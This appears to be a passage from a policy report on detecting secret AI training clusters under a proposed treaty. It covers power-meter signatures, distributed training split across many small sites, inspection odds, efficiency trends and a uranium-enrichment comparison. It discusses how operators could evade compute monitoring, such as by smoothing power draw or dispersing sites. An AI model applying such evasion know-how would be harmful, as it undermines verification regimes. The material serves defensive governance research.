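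Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption that satellite images and power records fail independently is reasonable for some errors, such as a cloud over the site or a mistake in the utility's database, but less so for cryptocurrency mines, which look suspicious in both kinds of data, or for a state trying to defeat both methods.

The most useful second method is one that can distinguish AI clusters from the sites that the first method confuses with them. Purchase records can do this for cryptocurrency mines, because miners buy specialized machines instead of GPUs. People are another good source of evidence, because most ways of defeating a technical method require help. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who wants to tamper with chips has to involve staff who could report it, so trying harder to defeat one method can make another more likely to work.

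Searchers can also repeat a measurement at the same site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to recognize training at a site that has declared only inference, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Each test covers five minutes and has a false alarm rate of 1%. There are 288 such periods in a day, so an innocent site would cause about three false alarms daily, and a single alarm would be very weak evidence of training. But if a disguised training run set off the alarm in 5% of the periods, it would cause about 100 alarms in a week, compared with about 20 at an innocent site, and the searcher could easily tell the two sites apart.

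Repeating a test doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time. For example, an unrelated machine with a rhythm like a training run's could cause false alarms all week. Still, Kimpson and colleagues report that their method withstands most of the attempts to disguise training that they tried, and that the others slow the training or make it less effective. Smoothing out a site's power draw may therefore protect an operator less than it first appears.

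### Splitting a project over many small sites

An operator who can't hide one large site might use many small ones. Training normally requires very fast links between chips, but a family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so an ordinary internet connection can be fast enough.

Rahman built a simulator of distributed training and concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute using sites too small to require registration under any proposal. At a typical broadband speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data center, mainly because the copies of the model diverge as they train on different data, and combining them wastes some of the work. In Rahman's simulations, between 15% and 90% of the work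 is preserved when the copies are combined.

The cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost less than $2 million for a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at the EU's 10^25 and $3.8 billion at California's 10^26. The last step multiplies the compute by ten and the cost by more than 120. Many companies could afford the first two, but only a state or a very rich company could afford the third. Rahman also estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than an efficient ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would.

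The largest published training run using these methods produced Covenant-72B with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit and a twentieth of the EU's. Rahman's estimates for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP are therefore for runs about 2 and 200 times as large. He fitted the simulator mainly to experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and his largest cases have up to 250 times as many. He says his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic about how well the training would work, but he also assumes that the developer has enough data and that all the sites finish each round together.

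The estimates for large runs are uncertain. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator with faster connections and found that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 130 to 300 small sites, compared with several thousand in Rahman's version. The difference matters because a project with fewer sites is harder to find.

Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against a private group | Against a state | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
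|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

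He rejects traffic monitoring because the data is encrypted and each site would send no more than many households do. A chip register looks more promising because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which are harder to obtain unnoticed. However, many existing chips can't report their location, and an operator could mix them with newer ones.

The 1,280-gigabyte limit in MIRI's draft treaty comes from the memory rule. Without the rule, an operator could use chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, which suit this kind of training. Rahman estimates that the rule makes an operator use about five times as many sites and raises the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of his work, says that the rule nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale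 model. In both versions, the extra sites probably help a searcher more than the extra cost does.

### The searcher's advantage

Each small site may be hard to find, but a searcher only has to find one to learn that something is wrong. Suppose a project has 100 sites, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery. The chance that a searcher finds at least one is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

Splitting a cluster can therefore give its operator little protection. If a single site with 10,000 chips had a 90% chance of discovery, dividing it into these 100 sites would lower the searcher's chance of finding at least one only to 87%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a project with 100,000 chips spread over 20 data centers. If each data center had a 10% chance of discovery, the searcher would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

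The result depends heavily on the chance of detecting each site. If that chance is 0.2% instead of 2%, the chance of finding any of the 100 sites falls to 18%. The result also depends on each site's detection being independent of the others. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether the method works on small sites at all, the method will find either many of them or none, and the chance of finding at least one will be close to 2% however many sites there are.

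Utilities have found loads this small. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, in Canada, compared readings from power lines with customers' meters to locate illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. He estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as sixteen H100s with their cooling, and that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison only detects stolen electricity, but other utilities have identified customers from their metered use. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and a sixteen-chip site would use about seven times that.

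A site with its own meter also stands out because its load is steady. Utilities measure this with the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and would be close to 1 for an AI cluster. Parshall looked at buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts. In a sample of 796 with real meter data, six had a load factor above 0.9. In a computer model representing about 492,000 American buildings, only seven or eight did.

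Those two results imply very different numbers of false leads. If the real sample were typical, about 3,700 of the 492,000 buildings would have such a steady load. This larger number is safer for planning because simulated buildings probably lack some of the oddities of real ones. A national government could still manage a list of 3,700 buildings, which is much shorter than the list of hundreds of thousands of customers that could have a steady load judging by total electricity use alone. With good meter data, power records can therefore be much more useful for finding small clusters than a comparison of average loads suggests.

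Sites behind a larger customer's meter are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could each host sixteen H100s in this way. Inspectors could visit a random sample of them, and the number of visits they would need depends on how many sites the project has:

| Training run | Sites with 16 H100s | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if small sites can hide in much larger hosts |
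|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Each figure gives a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to visit only about 2% of the possible hosts over the two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the figure in the first row is conceivable.

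Random inspection works best against the largest projects and is nearly useless for enforcing the strictest proposed limit, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, because a run at that limit might need only one or two sites. To have the same 95% chance of finding at least one site, inspectors would have to visit 78% of the 235,000 hosts if there were two sites and 95% if there were only one.

For the main figures, Parshall assumes that inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit. If they missed half the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. The estimates also leave out off-grid power and apply only to a government that can enter buildings in its own country. Rivals allow each other far less access. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022.

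The chance of discovery that is high enough to deter a project depends on what the operator expects to gain. In the standard model that Parshall uses, a rational operator goes ahead only if:

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the operator values success nine times as much as it fears the penalty, it will go ahead unless the chance of being caught is at least 90%. The 87% chance in the example with 100 sites is slightly too low to deter it.

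### What finding one site reveals

A searcher with an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 sites would find only two on average. The project would then lose 2% of its chips, and newer versions of distributed training can continue when sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across all the suspected sites instead of raiding them one at a time.

The first discovery may not prove that a larger project exists. A site with sixteen H100s would be legal under the draft treaty, and MIRI notes the site's owner could deny doing anything prohibited. The hardware looks the same whether it is helping to train a secret model or doing a small company's ordinary work. Investigators might also have trouble tracing the site's internet traffic to the other sites, and the staff may not know where those sites are.

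Finding one site could expose the whole network. Inspectors may find invoices from a shared supplier, payments from a common owner, or a technician who has visited other sites. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site also holds a complete copy of the model. If inspectors can read it, they may be able to show that the model is too large for sixteen chips to have trained alone in the time available.

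The chance that a technician reveals the other sites depends on how many people the project employs. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because it expects tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Parshall estimates that a site with sixteen chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain 130 sites if the sites were close together. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual, but few of them would know about more than one site. MIRI's argument is much weaker for a project of that size, and a searcher who finds one site may have to identify the one or two people who know where the others are.

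## How efficiency moves the threshold

A project that needs a hundred small sites today might fit into a handful of them in three years, because new chips do more computation per watt and new training methods reach a given level of ability with less computation.

People tend to use "the threshold" for two quantities. One is the power draw of the smallest site that a search method can find. The other is the power that a job needs, such as training a model of a given ability within a year. Efficiency gains mainly lower the power a job needs. They have little effect on the smallest detectable site, because a 10-megawatt site gives off 10 megawatts of heat whichever chips it holds. Physical search stops working for a job once that job needs less power than the smallest detectable site draws.

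The previous section's estimate of 10,000 H100e is for a site full of actual H100s. If the operator installs chips that do twice as much computation per watt, the same building with the same chillers holds 20,000 H100e. A searcher should therefore state the detection threshold in megawatts and convert it to H100e for each new generation of chips.

### Computation per watt

Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The same article gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its main example is also closer to the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. An older measurement, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), paired the 40% with a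 doubling time of two years, and those two figures agree.

Data for whole sites give a similar range. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies that capacity per watt grew about 43% a year. It also found that the computing capacity of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while their electricity use doubled each year, which implies that capacity per watt grew 25% a year.

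A gain of 1.4x a year is therefore a reasonable guess, if slightly high. Epoch AI also reports a gain of 1.6x a year, but that measures speed per chip, and newer chips draw more power. Future gains may be slower, because some of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to go further.

The efficiency of running finished models has improved faster than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on the newest open models. That is a vendor's best case, but even a fraction of it would be a large gain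 for someone running a model in secret.

### How much less training a given ability takes

Estimates of progress in training methods vary much more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

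The data are too thin to settle how fast training efficiency improves. Most researchers look for models that reach the same score as earlier ones with less training compute, but only a few models have both a known score and a known training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found improvements of 2x to 400x a year this way, with a median of about 10x, and calls the method "quite unreliable". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if that rate held for a year.

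The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds efficiency gains of only about 1.6x a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model's ability. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

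The rate to plan for therefore depends on the kind of project. Someone using a hidden cluster to copy an ability that published models already have can borrow from those models, so the faster rates may apply. Someone trying to build a model better than any other has no such model to borrow from. For a searcher who doesn't know which kind of project to expect, 3x a year is a moderate assumption.

### From 10 megawatts to a tenth of one

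The two rates multiply:

power needed after t years = power needed today / (hardware gain × training gain)^t

Suppose a job today needs a site with a 10-megawatt supply. Each H100 uses up to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and electrical losses, so the site could run about 5,000 of them. At 40% utilization, they could perform around 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The table shows how quickly the job's power needs fall under different assumptions.

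| Hardware gain a year | Training gain a year | Power needed after three years | Time until the job needs 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 3x | 0.09 MW | 2.9 years |
| 1.4x | 3x | 0.13 MW | 3.2 years |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 0.9 MW | 5.7 years |
| 1.4x | 10x | 0.004 MW | 1.7 years |
| 1.06x | 1.5x | 2.5 MW | 9.9 years |

At 0.1 megawatts, the job would draw about half as much power as a supermarket. With a training gain of 3x, its power draw falls to that level in about three years whether hardware improves by 1.4x or 1.6x. The training gain affects the timing far more than the hardware gain does, and it is the number researchers know least about.

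The hardware gain also depends on getting new chips. An operator who diverted some H100s and can't replace them benefits only from better training methods. If those methods improve 3x a year, the 10-megawatt job would need about 0.4 megawatts after three years instead of 0.13. Tracking new chips therefore slows the fall in power needed, even if no one finds the old ones.

The last row uses rates that Rahman assumes for a world under MIRI's draft treaty, after corresponding with its authors. The treaty is meant to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but he expects it to succeed only in part, with hardware still improving by 6% a year and software by 50%. His hardware figure is for computation per dollar, but it can also be used for computation per watt because the two have improved at about the same rate, according to Epoch AI. It isn't obvious how a treaty would limit software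 progress to 50% a year when anyone with a few chips can test an idea.

Slower progress also has a drawback for the searcher. When chips and methods improve quickly, a very long training run is pointless, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

longest run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

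Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. With current rates of 1.37x, 3x and 3.5x, the limit is about four and a half months. With the treaty's slower rates, it is 740 days. A developer who spends 740 days on a job needs less than a fifth as many chips as one who finishes in four and a half months. The treaty would therefore slow the yearly fall in cluster size but encourage smaller clusters from the start. However, inspectors would have about two years to find them.

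### Whether the gains reach small clusters

The projection assumes that improvements found in huge training runs also help in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed individual improvements made since 2012, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy.

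In the smallest runs, of about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, even after the researchers added estimates from other studies for changes they could not test. They extrapolated a reduction of about 3,360-fold for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. Most of the difference came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the run.

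These experiments suggest that small operators gain less from progress, but "small" here means far below the size of any cluster that a treaty would regulate. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100s perform 10^15 FLOP in about a sixth of a second and reach 1.3 × 10^22 in 24 days. Three years of 3x annual gains would cut the 6 × 10^25 FLOP of the 10-megawatt job by a factor of 27, to about 2 × 10^24, which is still more than a hundred times the 2023 figure. Clusters of the size that worries a searcher are therefore large enough to get most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues describe.

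Their results give another reason to expect slower progress. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers can't make either change again. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may have come from companies getting more out of these two changes as their training runs grew. If a treaty capped the size of runs, this source of progress would end.

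The evidence for this is limited too. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over several powers of ten. They did not run experiments on training data, which is a major cause of progress according to Epoch AI's article. The article notes that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data might help small runs as much as large ones. A searcher would be unwise to count on the slower rates.

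### How soon leading abilities fit on one server

Training is only part of the problem, because someone who obtains a finished model needs only enough hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The largest open-weight models need only one or two servers, as the figures for Kimi K3 showed. This suggests that leading hacking ability can move from a company's data center to a machine in a closet in little more than half a year.

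The lag for a single gaming GPU seems somewhat longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on common benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old. The lag on difficult real work is probably longer, because developers can tune small models to do well on benchmarks.

Tunguz reports in *Intelligence per Watt* that models on local computers matched cloud models on 71% of queries in 2025, up from 23% in 2023. Useful work per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. But everyday questions make up much of what people ask, and Tunguz notes that the cloud is still essential for long, multi-step reasoning. Such reasoning is closer to what a dangerous project would need.

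Falling prices also suggest that a given ability soon needs less hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between companies, and competition doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

Better satellites or meters won't help much against an ability that already exists in a published model, because physical searches can't find one server. Physical searches remain useful against training new models and against running a model for many users or thousands of agents. Governments could also lengthen the lag by restricting the publication of weights, so that an operator would have to train or steal a model.

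### Denser racks give off the same heat per watt

New hardware also takes up less space. By Rahman's figures, one of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks has the 16-bit speed of about 164 H100s. Those H100s would fill about 20 eight-chip servers, or five racks with four servers each, so the floor area under the racks falls by about four-fifths. Power falls by less than half, from about 210 kilowatts for the old servers to more than 100 kilowatts for the new rack.

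All of that power still becomes heat, which has to leave the building. A 10-megawatt site might need only about 60 of the new racks, covering just under 40 square meters, not counting aisles and pumps, but it would need ten or more large chillers outside.

This makes a purpose-built site stand out more, because the same chillers surround a smaller building. It also gives an operator more buildings to choose from. Sixty racks could fit in one corner of a factory that already has a substation and a row of cooling towers. An analyst would then have to notice that the factory was using too much power and cooling.

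### Growth, rivalry and better searching

A fixed job needs less power every year, but the leading projects need more. Existing satellites are good enough to find their sites. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled annually. The largest site Epoch AI lists for August 2024 had 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the current record as 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, and forecasts that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

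A hidden cluster also falls behind the leading AI projects. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year and methods improve by 3x a year, so the leading projects' effective compute grows 15x a year. The effective compute of a cluster limited to 10 megawatts grows 4.2x a year if its owner replaces all the chips every year, and 3x if the owner keeps the old ones, so the cluster falls behind by a factor of 3.6 to 5 each year.

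How reassuring this is depends on the threat. If the danger is that a rival state gains a military or economic lead, only a cluster near the frontier matters, and the smallest dangerous cluster may grow over time. Defenders with much stronger models could also reduce some threats, for example by fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the hidden model doesn't have to outperform other models. The compute it needs falls every year, regardless of how large frontier projects become.

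A treaty that stopped frontier growth would weaken the first kind of reassurance, because a hidden cluster could then catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty's compute limit would have to fall over time to keep covering dangerous abilities. They suggest studying whether bans on some kinds of research could slow this decline, but don't estimate by how much.

Searchers are also improving, though it is less clear that they are finding smaller sites. Epoch AI's project has covered far more of the world's AI compute by finding more very large sites. It grew from 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025 to 86 sites with an estimated 44% in September 2026. World capacity was probably around 40 million H100e by then, which implies an average of about 200,000 H100e per site, compared with 190,000 for the first 13.

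AI could make it much cheaper to scan images of a whole country, compare them with permits and meter records, and rank the suspicious buildings. But searchers would have to lower their detection threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.13 megawatts within three years to keep pace with efficiency gains of 4.2x a year. Sharper images and faster analysis can't do that alone, because even in a perfect photograph, a 0.1-megawatt cluster looks like a shop with air conditioning. The improvement would have to come from access to meter data and buildings.

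### What happened with uranium enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have already lost a physical signature to a more efficient process. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on, and enrichment raises that share. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Most later plants use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin the gas so fast that the heavier atoms move toward the wall.

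| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per unit of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) | about 2,500 kWh | about 50 kWh |
| Average power to enrich one bomb's worth a year (about 5,000 units) | 1.4 MW | 30 kW |
| Example | K-25, Tennessee, 1945: about 490,000 m² of floor | Yongbyon, North Korea, 2010: roughly 2,000 m² |

The two examples had very different outputs, so their floor areas are not a fair comparison of the technologies. The 1.4 megawatts is also only an average calculated from the energy figures. A small diffusion plant was impractical because making any bomb-grade uranium by diffusion requires a long chain of stages.

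The big plants were easy to notice and even to measure. In 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer from the Boston Edison power company helping the CIA, used a Soviet magazine's photograph of a control room to work out how the Urals electricity grid supplied the region's nuclear plants. Analysts could then estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching from the power the plants used.

That approach is of little use against a small centrifuge plant. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. They had installed the plant in an existing building at Yongbyon, and outside analysts had not publicly identified it, even though Yongbyon is one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. At the capacity they claimed, the plant would have needed roughly 50 to 200 kilowatts, depending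 on how efficient the centrifuges were.

After centrifuges made electricity use no longer useful for detecting uranium enrichment, governments still detected secret programs through purchases, human sources and digging. American officials suspected for years that North Korea was enriching uranium, largely because of what it had tried to buy abroad. In 2003, the seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya helped expose that country's program. Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's underground plant at Fordow while it was under construction and revealed it in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium.

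The same shift seems likely for AI, but the comparison understates the difficulty of detection. Centrifuges cut the energy for each unit of enrichment about fifty-fold, but physics fixes the amount of enrichment a bomb needs. AI developers keep reducing both the energy per calculation and the number of calculations needed. At 4.2x a year, they would match the centrifuge's fifty-fold saving in less than three years and then continue. A training run also leaves nothing like the uranium particles from enrichment, which inspectors can find on a cotton swab.

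In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea learned to build their own centrifuges, but almost every advanced AI chip comes from one company's factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for such chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. If efficiency eventually made simpler chips good enough, they say, a secret factory could become possible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.
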